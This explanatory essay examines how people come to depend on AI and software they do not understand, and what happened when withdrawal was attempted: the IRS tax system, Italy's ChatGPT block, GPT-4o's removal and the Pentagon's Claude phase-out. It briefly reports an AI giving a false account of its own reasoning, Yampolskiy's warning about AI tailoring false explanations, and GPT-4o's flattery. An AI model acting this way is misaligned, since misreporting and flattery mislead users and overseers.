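Compilers produce vast amounts of machine code that programmers stopped reading long ago. This does little harm, because a compiler translates a program whose meaning a person has already fixed, in a language with exact rules. An AI agent that receives a request in ordinary English, however, has to decide much of what the program will do, and those decisions are what Naur's theory is about. If nobody reviews them, it is possible that no person has ever held the theory of the program. Arbesman quotes an anonymous programmer whose employer had required staff to use AI agents for all code. A year later, the code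 was about three times its former size and nobody could explain how most of it worked. This is a single unverified story, but it fits Naur's account.

Engineers can also ask an AI to explain the code. This may work well, and a model that answers reliably and makes sound changes would itself pass much of Naur's test. The engineers would then control the program through a second system they do not understand, much as office managers control the temperature through a thermostat. That is enough while the model works, but it leaves them little to fall back on when the model makes a mistake.

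### Are some explanations beyond any human?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no amount of time or effort would let people fully understand some decisions of an advanced AI. He claims that no explanation of these decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that if an AI did give a completely accurate explanation, no human could completely understand it.

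He illustrates the problem with a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that lists all hundred, with all the network's weights, helps nobody. Mentioning only the two most important facts makes the explanation readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the result.

Yampolskiy tries to make this rigorous with a fact about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each three-digit string its own shorter code. The same holds at any length, so some strings cannot be shortened without losing information. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the data and the model behind a decision, and infers that some decisions have no short, exact explanation.

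Most possible strings have no pattern and can't be compressed, but that doesn't show that any decision people care about is incompressible. Ordinary computer files are full of patterns, so they can often be compressed to a fraction of their size. A network that predicts well has presumably found patterns too. An explanation can also be exact while leaving out a great deal. If an applicant has no income and large debts, and no values of the other 98 facts could have changed the answer, those two facts fully explain the refusal. Other refusals may depend on all hundred.

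He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. This would follow if understanding something meant holding a copy of it. But a memory card has more possible states than anyone could list in the lifetime of the universe, and engineers understand it because every cell follows the same rule. For very large systems, Ashby advised merging the states that behave alike.

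A third argument is that people may not be intelligent enough. Yampolskiy supposes that some concepts require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever had, and compares explaining a superintelligence's decisions to adults with explaining quantum physics to a small child. But IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult ideas are. People also come to understand hard things by writing them down, breaking them into parts and building on earlier work. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* suggests that learning what a superior intelligence knows might happen in stages, over generations. The analogy with a child therefore fits a single conversation better than it fits a civilisation that keeps learning.

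Chess is better evidence for Yampolskiy's view than his theorems are. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these positions the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can replay the moves but cannot say what most of them are for. There may be no explanation shorter than the moves themselves, but nobody has proved this either, and someone may yet find a principle that makes sense of them.

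Yampolskiy has not established that any particular system is beyond human understanding for a particular purpose, and his standard of complete accuracy is much stricter than most purposes require. But his mortgage example identifies a practical danger, which is that people given a simplified explanation usually can't tell what it leaves out. He also warns that an advanced AI could tailor a false explanation to its listener. Anthropic's 2025 study found a mild example of an inaccurate explanation. A model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

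### Slowing the systems down

If understanding cannot grow fast enough, people could slow the growth of capability. Under the strictest version of this policy, a company would not build a more capable model until it understood its current one well enough to vouch for it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports a looser version from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote in September 2026 that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. OpenAI is itself a leader in the AI race, and it wants to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years.

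The strict policy needs a measure of understanding, and the share of neurons that researchers can describe is a poor one. Researchers could instead write down how a model will behave in new situations before they run it, and count how often they are right. A company that did this would know whether its understanding was gaining on its models or falling behind. Outsiders would have to choose the situations, because the company could pick easy ones.

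Developers could also build systems that are easier to understand. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, blames the opacity of AI on current design methods, which produce huge networks. Unlike almost everything else engineers have built, he argues, these networks have no separate parts that they can examine and change one at a time. The discoveries about neurons suggest he exaggerated in calling the networks totally incomprehensible, but he is right that developers choose their methods. They have had little reason to choose others, since no mainstream alternative matches the abilities of large networks.

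Neither a slowdown nor a new design would help people understand the systems they already use. A firm that stopped adding to software its staff cannot explain would still have to use that software to run its payroll.

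## What makes dependence hard to undo?

A firm that wants to replace its old payroll program could commission a new one, go back to clerks or pay another company to do the work. Any of these would cost money and might leave staff unpaid for a month, so the firm will probably wait another year. By then replacing the program may cost more, because other programs have come to rely on it and the clerks who used to do the work have retired. This can happen even if the program is simple and well documented.

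### Built into the structure

Weizenbaum claimed in 1972 that people cannot abandon large programs past a certain threshold. He explained why more fully in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, where he argued that once people have built a computer into a structure and connected it to the structure's vital parts, they cannot remove it without fatally damaging the whole. He conceded that this is nearly a tautology, but thought it worth saying as a reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be an irreversible commitment.

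He also wrote that society after the war did not need the computer to survive, but that government and business adopted it so eagerly that it became essential to the survival of the society it had helped to shape. If he was right, people's inability to do without a system now is not evidence that they needed it before they adopted it.

ERMA, a machine that processed cheques for Bank of America, is a good test of this claim. Weizenbaum joined General Electric in 1955 to help build it. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work, reports that Americans wrote four billion cheques in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and that bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. If clerks kept working at the same speed, banks would have needed three and a half times as many in 1960 as in 1943. They could have hired them, charged more for each cheque, or looked for another way to move money. Once they had the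 machine, they had little reason to do any of these, and the number of cheques could keep growing. A bank that later wanted to return to clerks would have needed far more of them than it had ever employed.

So the banks had alternatives, as Weizenbaum said, though perhaps not cheap ones. His tautology also doesn't settle how much damage removing a system does, or whether people can replace it piece by piece, as IBM did with much of OS/360. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) call irreversible steps in a society's use of a technology "ratchet effects" and argue that complexity makes them difficult for individuals to reverse. For example, someone can give up a smartphone but cannot make banks, employers and railways stop assuming that everyone has one.

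### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people rarely correct a harmful technology in time. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

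*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can measure the harm, but people have arranged so much else around the car that changing it means changing many other things. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects become visible only as people deploy it widely and build it into their economic and social life. That same process makes the harm harder to correct.

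Entrenchment can also reinforce itself, as in the "hedging circle" that Collingridge described in electricity supply. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast and justifies further building. Saving energy or generating it locally then looks like the riskier choice, although the planners' own decisions helped create the demand.

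Collingridge advised people to prefer corrigible technologies, which let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Many small power stations are more corrigible than a few huge ones, though each unit of electricity may cost more. Croy objected that people cannot know the value of this flexibility in advance. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could say what it would cost to monitor or reverse it, and the mistakes may turn out to be too minor to justify paying for flexibility. He also thought that Collingridge had exaggerated people's ignorance, since the consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

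Croy is right that no one can calculate the correct price. But some warning signs are visible from the start, and Genus and Stirling list the ones that Collingridge used: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Even without knowing what will go wrong with a plant, a planner can tell that it will be hard to correct if it takes ten years to build. Croy's own recommendation, that at least some of the options under development should be corrigible, is modest enough that his objections do not undermine it.

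### When each user makes leaving harder for the next

In Collingridge's example, the car became entrenched after it had spread, but economists have also studied how one technology comes to exclude its rivals while it is spreading. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considered technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable to the next user as more people adopt them. This happens because users find faults, makers improve the design, and newcomers benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else.

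Suppose firms choose one after another between two technologies, A and B. The first firm to adopt A would get a benefit of 10, and each adoption raises the benefit for the next adopter by 1. B's benefit starts at 4 but rises by 3 with each adoption. The first firm chooses A because 10 is more than 4. That raises A's benefit to 11 for the second firm, which also chooses A, as does every firm after it.

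| Firms that have adopted A | Benefit of A to the next firm | Benefit of B to the next firm | Subsidy that would make B equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The first ten firms get 145 between them. If all ten had chosen B, they would have got 175, and the eleventh firm would get 34 instead of 20. Every firm made the best choice open to it, but the result is worse for all of them together. A subsidy of slightly more than 6 would have led the first firm to choose B, while the eleventh would need more than 16. This is lock-in, in which an earlier choice persists because leaving it costs more than staying.

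In Arthur's main model, firms also have different tastes, and chance decides which technology wins. Half of them naturally prefer A and the other half B. A firm of the first kind gets

a + r·n_A from A, and b + r·n_B from B,

where a is greater than b, r is the gain from each earlier adopter, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of firms that have already adopted each technology. It gives up its favourite once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. If a is 10, b is 5 and r is 2, that happens when B is three firms ahead. Let the firms that prefer B have the same numbers in reverse. If the two kinds arrive in random order, one technology will sooner or later get three ahead, on average after nine purchases, and every later firm will choose it. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the firms' preferences, which are perfectly balanced.

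Arthur also imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to keep left, everyone does, and no one would switch to the right for a small reward. The islanders understand the rule completely, but they can only change it together, as Sweden did when it switched its traffic from left to right overnight in 1967.

In the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), firms cannot wait, look ahead or negotiate, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A real company with a better product might sell it at a loss until it caught on. But the paper also found that lock-in can get worse when firms correctly anticipate what others will choose.

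Some economists would not count every such case as a problem. An article on path dependence at FindLaw uses "lock-in" only for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it would not cost much. By that standard, a firm has made no mistake if it keeps an inferior program because replacing it would cost more than the firm would gain. This is a sensible test of whether a market has failed, but it is little help to someone who wants to leave, because the high cost of switching is what keeps them dependent.

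Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who hand work to AI without checking it. The benefit to each of them is

U = P(n)/C + r·n

Here n is the number of people who delegate in this way, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort it takes to get them, and r is the advantage of working as others do. The returns Arthur describes rise with every new adopter, but Hila expects P to fall past a certain level of adoption, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them.

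Suppose C is 1, r is 0.05, and quality starts at 8 and falls by 0.03 with each new user. The benefit is then 8 + 0.02n. Suppose too that careful checking is worth 9 to anyone who does it. A few enthusiasts delegate anyway, perhaps because they enjoy it. Once more than 50 people delegate, delegating is worth more than 9, and even careful workers gain by switching to it. With 100 users, each gets a benefit of 10, although the quality of the work has dropped from 8 to 5.

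Hila calls the outcome a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, but all would be better off if everyone checked. In the example above, delegating benefits a person only after others have started. The two problems need different remedies. One agreement was enough for Swedish drivers, because they had no wish to return to the left once everyone had moved. In a prisoner's dilemma everyone is tempted to break the agreement, so somebody has to keep enforcing it. Hila suggests audits, penalties and rules requiring people to disclose how they produced their work.

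Hila's paper contains no measurements, so nobody knows whether quality falls as adoption rises, or how fast. Hila also thinks delegation may be unstable if errors pile up, and that a minority who care about checking could stop delegation from becoming universal.

### Skills that nobody practises

If Hila is right that people who delegate lose the ability to judge the results, they cannot simply resume the work when they want to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But she observed that designers still leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). The most important of these tasks is usually taking over when the automation fails.

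Taking over from an automated system requires skills that deteriorate without use. A plant's first operators may manage well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, and the more unusual the situation will probably be when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* argues that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. A very reliable system can therefore create more dependence than one that breaks down often.

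Bainbridge's argument was not based on an experiment, but later studies partly support it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who rarely flew by hand could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. Practice seems to matter most for the skills needed to understand an unexpected problem.

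Doctors may lose skill much faster. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors then used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

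The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the AI to point things out. But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, so something else could have changed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The study did not follow the doctors after they stopped using the AI, so it can't show whether they had lost a skill or only a habit of attention that might return within days.

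A randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor version told to give hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those with only books and notes. The tutor group did about as well as the book group.

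These pupils were learning new material, so the experiment shows that they failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one. It was run in one school with a model that is now old. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the gap would have lasted. The tutor's result is encouraging because it suggests that the harm came from how pupils used the AI and that a different design can prevent it.

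### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to turn such findings into a theory of when dependence becomes irreversible. Their model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1: human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which comes only from the tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing or have little left to learn. ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again from zero knowledge. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the simulations, the learning rate, α, is 0.05 and the forgetting rate, β, is 0.03.

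Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, and D̄ is the average amount that people delegate. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ, both 0.5, set the strength of these two influences.

If K is below 1, the model has two stable states with a tipping point between them. In one, people are fully skilled and delegate nothing. If they start delegating a little, they stop again because the AI is worse than they are. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill. They learn nothing because they never practise, and they keep delegating because the AI is much better than they are.

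Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K, which represents the AI's capability. The people's average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The researchers concluded that beyond a threshold near 0.85, a slightly better AI causes human skill to collapse. They estimated that GPT-4 reached this threshold in March 2023, based on AI benchmark scores divided by those of human experts.

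The threshold depends heavily on people's initial capability and how much they delegate at the start. Because γ and δ are equal, the second equation makes delegation grow whenever D is greater than H − K. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent of their tasks. If K is 0.9, the AI is better than they are from the first step, so D rises above 0.1. It can then only keep rising, because H − K can never exceed 0.1. Fully skilled people who delegated 5 per cent of their tasks to the same AI would drift back to delegating nothing. So 0.85 is not a general limit on how good AI can safely become. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model, and say that current evidence does not support it directly.

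They also tested a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI, with K at 0.9:

| Tasks done without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10 per cent | 0.218 |
| 20 per cent | 0.305 |
| 30 per cent | 0.418 |
| 40 per cent | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues recommend a 20 per cent rule, or one day in five, which preserves 92 per cent more capability than having no rule. But that still leaves capability at 0.305, less than two-fifths of what people started with. The paper's threshold for resilience is 0.5, which only the 40 per cent rule reached.

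People lose more skill under the printed equations than in the simulations. If they always delegate the same share D of their tasks, capability settles near 1 − βD/(α(1 − D)), or close to zero when that number is negative. With the paper's values, people must keep more than 37.5 per cent of the tasks to retain any substantial skill, and keeping 20 per cent would leave them with less than a hundredth of full capability. The simulations probably show a smaller loss because they assume that AI can do only 70 per cent of tasks, a setting that appears in neither equation. Practice helps in every version of the model, but the model is a poor guide to how much practice people need.

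The model also doesn't allow for people noticing the decline and objecting to it. In its second equation, people delegate less only when they are better than the AI, never because they worry about becoming worse. American aviation regulators have already acted on that worry by recommending that airline pilots fly by hand more often. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar criticism of other accounts in which AI gradually takes control from people. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance, conflict and changes of policy.

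### How irreversible is the loss?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They estimate the recovery time as 1/(αε), which equals 100/α, or 2,000 time units. Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating completely, D is zero and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it for the time, t, that people need to get from zero to capability H gives

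t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

For half of full capability, H is 0.5 and the fraction in the square brackets is 0.51/0.005 = 102. Its logarithm is about 4.62, so t is about 4.6/α, or 92 time units. The estimate of 2,000 is wrong because it assumes people keep learning as slowly as complete beginners, whereas in the equation they learn faster as they improve, until they approach mastery. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε.

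Losing the skill takes about as long as regaining it. Under full delegation, capability falls from 1 to 0.01 in 4.6/β, or 153 time units. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that a decade of decline would take centuries to reverse. Its time units do not correspond to any fixed number of months or years.

Dependence is hard to undo mainly because people keep delegating. Those who have lost their skill are much worse than the AI, so they have a strong reason to keep using it. If a few of them start delegating again during the recovery, delegation at first grows at a rate of γK, or 0.45 when K is 0.9, while capability grows at only about 0.05. The group would become dependent again long before it had relearned anything. To recover, people would have to avoid the AI for the whole period, and after 50 time units they would still have only a tenth of full capability.

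A hospital could not close while its doctors relearned their work. In the meantime, it would have to provide poor care, bring in skilled people from elsewhere, or keep using the AI for most patients while some doctors trained without it. The last option is usually the most practical, but it works only if the AI remains safe to use. Recovery could also take longer than the equation implies, because ε stands for teachers, textbooks and training schemes, which may also disappear.

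The evidence for the model is weak. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measured decline, using β = −ln(1 − decline)/t, a formula that will fit any one number perfectly. They include the Turkish experiment, although those pupils had not forgotten anything, and they treat 38 per cent of pilots failing certain tasks as if every pilot had lost 38 per cent of their skill.

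The paper's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The first equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores with only three fitted numbers, but most of that variation is probably between countries, since a country that scored well in 2003 usually scored fairly well later. The equation also needs a starting value for each country, beyond the three fitted numbers. If the starting values come from the scores themselves, the model uses 15 more numbers of a kind that the paper counts against rival models.

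This test uses time online as a proxy for delegation, and almost all the data predate ChatGPT. Average scores across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 11 points from 2003 to 2018 and by another 17 points by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish a cause. The threshold and the trap depend on the second equation, which the test does not use, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for or against them.

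Another objection is that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns by hand. Park and colleagues examined a two-skill version of the model, in which total capability rose slightly if people spent all the time they saved on the second skill. The gain disappeared once the AI was good at both.

### What does incomprehension add?

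Increasing returns, entrenchment and loss of skill can all make people depend on something they understand. Arthur's drivers understand the rule of the road, and IBM's engineers understood the file formats they could not change. Explaining how such a system works would therefore not end their dependence on it.

Before people can stop depending on a system, they must decide what its replacement has to do, and this is harder when they do not understand the system. How much harder depends on what they do not understand. Suppose an office uses a language model to sort its letters. No one can explain how the model reaches its decisions, but the staff know which letters should go to which department. They still need the letters sorted, but they could switch to another model or to clerks and check the results, so not knowing how the model works hardly matters.

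A company may not know everything that a thirty-year-old billing program does. Programmers have added rules to handle particular customers, taxes and errors in other programs, and nobody has a complete list, so the company cannot tell anyone what a replacement must do. Hyrum's law, an observation from software engineering, holds that if a system has enough users, somebody will come to depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its makers promised. For example, a report may arrive at 6 a.m. every day for no particular reason, and another department may rely on having it by then to start its day.

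Ashby's method for a black box partly solves this problem. The company can run a new program beside the old one, give both the same inputs and compare the outputs. But when the outputs differ, someone has to decide whether the old program is making a mistake or following a rule that matters. If no one knows, the safe course is to copy everything, including the mistakes, which leaves the company with a second program it does not understand. Months of testing might also miss a rule for rare cases, such as leap years or bankrupt customers.

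When no one understands a system, the cost of replacing it is also hard to estimate. A manager who knows that a replacement will cost £2 million can weigh that against the benefits, but one who is told it might cost between £1 million and £20 million, and might stop the company from sending bills, will probably leave the decision to a successor. Meanwhile the program acquires more rules and more users. Collingridge's dilemma assumed that people gain the knowledge they need late, but a system like this can become expensive to change while they still lack it.

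Loss of skill makes dependence harder to undo, because the people who once did the work by hand were often the only ones who knew what it involved. If the programmers have left too, they have taken their understanding of the program, which Naur called its theory, with them. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new forms of path dependence as AI agents take over the writing, testing and maintenance of software. Before a company could give up agents that maintain code no employee has ever read, it would need people who could take over that code. It might ask the agents to write the specification for their own replacement, but its staff could not independently check whether anything was missing.

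## What happened when people tried to withdraw?

A contract may let a firm cancel a service at a month's notice even though the firm could not send bills without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between a nominal right to withdraw and delegation that people can reverse in practice. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, they argue, but find stopping it increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, people who have kept their skills, and tested procedures for switching over can all make stopping easier.

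They offer no measurements, but governments, companies and ordinary users have tried to withdraw often enough to provide a rough test of the idea. The attempts differ in whether a substitute was ready, whether anyone knew everything the old system did, how long the change took and who bore the burden.

### The Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s. Its programmers wrote it in assembly language, which is close to a computer's own instructions. An early project to replace the file was called CADE 1. The Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* reports that in 2004 an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, called CADE the "linchpin" of the agency's modernisation. Most of the agency's other systems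 depended, directly or indirectly, on the file's data.

CADE 1 did not replace the file, and in 2009 the IRS began again with CADE 2. Nextgov's *A 60-year-old IRS IT system won't finish modernizing until 2030* (2021) reported that an important milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. The IRS then moved staff to other work and suspended two projects essential to the replacement. GAO's *Information Technology* concluded that the 2030 target no longer held and that nobody knew the new date. GAO had already warned that the file faced significant risks from its old programming languages and hardware and from a shortage of people able to maintain it.

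The hardest part of the job was replacing two programs that post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle them. The IRS started a project to rewrite them in Java, a modern language, in April 2016. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, describes how the IRS checked that the new programs' outputs matched those of the old ones.

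Some differences came from errors in the new code. Others came from oddities in the old system's logic or data that were harmless in daily use but that the new programs could not match. The IRS left a third group uncorrected after checking that they caused no trouble in other systems. The new programs were also too slow at first, taking 4.6 hours to finish a job with a three-hour limit until engineers doubled the programs' share of the mainframe.

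The IRS had intended to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before it ran the new programs alongside the old ones. By September 2023 its staff could see they would miss this target, so the chief information officer let the parallel run begin in April 2024 while programmers were still fixing defects. The parallel run would also skip the busiest part of the tax season, and the IRS would not finish testing the year-end work before the planned switch in January 2025. It therefore had to keep the old programs ready to take over again.

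The IRS chose to delay replacing its legacy processing system, although it estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. Its commissioner, Danny Werfel, said the agency would wait until after the 2025 tax season "out of an abundance of caution", as Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reports. The auditors could not determine which other projects the delay would hold up because the agency's strategic plan did not name them.

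The new programs have run in production since mid-2025, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Replacing the two old ones took about nine years. The IRS is still translating other parts of the file from assembly language to Java, and has used AI tools to improve some of the new code. It reports that new staff increasingly do not know the old languages, and that the few employees who know them are old enough to retire.

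This is a slow, partial success. The IRS could copy what the old programs did and investigate the exceptions, so it did not have to recover the reasons for every old rule. In fiscal year 2025 the agency spent about $194 million of public money on developing its tax account systems, a category that includes much besides the Master File, and another $98 million on running them. Taxpayers could continue filing returns throughout because the old system kept working until the new one was ready.

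### Two sudden removals

In 2023 people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT without having prepared for it. At the end of March the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing their personal data. The authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on such data, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to use their data.

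The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT using GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in other European countries. In their first analysis, which covered more than 8,000 users, Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet restrictions also rose, so some of the recovery probably came from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to work without it.

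A later version of the study covered more than 36,000 users and reached a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Because the estimate changed so much with the sample, it is weak evidence of how much anyone depended on ChatGPT, which was then only four months old. The study also cannot show what would happen after years of use, when people might have lost the skills they needed.

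OpenAI carried out the second removal itself. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o and other older models out of ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 was a ready substitute that did better on most tests, but many users complained that they had lost a tool they had built their work around, or a companion that was warmer than the new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. Within days, paying customers could choose GPT-4o again. Firms that used the model through OpenAI's programming interface had never lost it.

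OpenAI knew how GPT-4o performed on tests but had not realised how much some people valued its manner. No one had promised users a particular tone of voice, but some came to depend on it anyway, which is a good example of Hyrum's law. Part of what they missed may have been flattery, a fault that had led OpenAI to reverse an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went better for the company. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Most people had evidently moved to newer models during the six months in which they could compare them. The figure may understate how many were still attached to GPT-4o, because only paying customers could select it. Those who were still attached had two weeks' notice but no substitute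 they wanted.

### The Pentagon and Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave his department six months to phase out Claude. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military used Claude in the war.

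Hegseth had the authority to order the change, but his department had nothing ready to replace Claude. In early March Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In a memo dated 6 March, the department gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using the products on defence work by the same deadline. The memo allowed exemptions for critical operations "where no viable alternative exists", so the department accepted from the start that it might not be able to carry out the order everywhere.

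On 17 March the department's chief AI officer said that it would be more than a month before the department could start moving its operations in Iran to other models, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. Much of the work involved the software around the model. The main example was Maven, a Palantir platform that supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people who said that Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude.

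Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains the other causes of delay. Engineers had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The people who used Claude had also learned its weaknesses by trial and error. They would have to do the same with a new model, and until they had, they might not recognise its mistakes.

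The department found other suppliers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, says that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of technology, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael also claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

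Michael had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to email, so the comparison does not show that the new models were worse.

The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over a month after his deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, cites several people who said that Claude had still been in use the week before, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Some of them said it was built into Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had moved months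 earlier, unless these sources were describing the past or different parts of the platform. Officials may not have known everywhere Claude was still running, or they may have overstated the progress.

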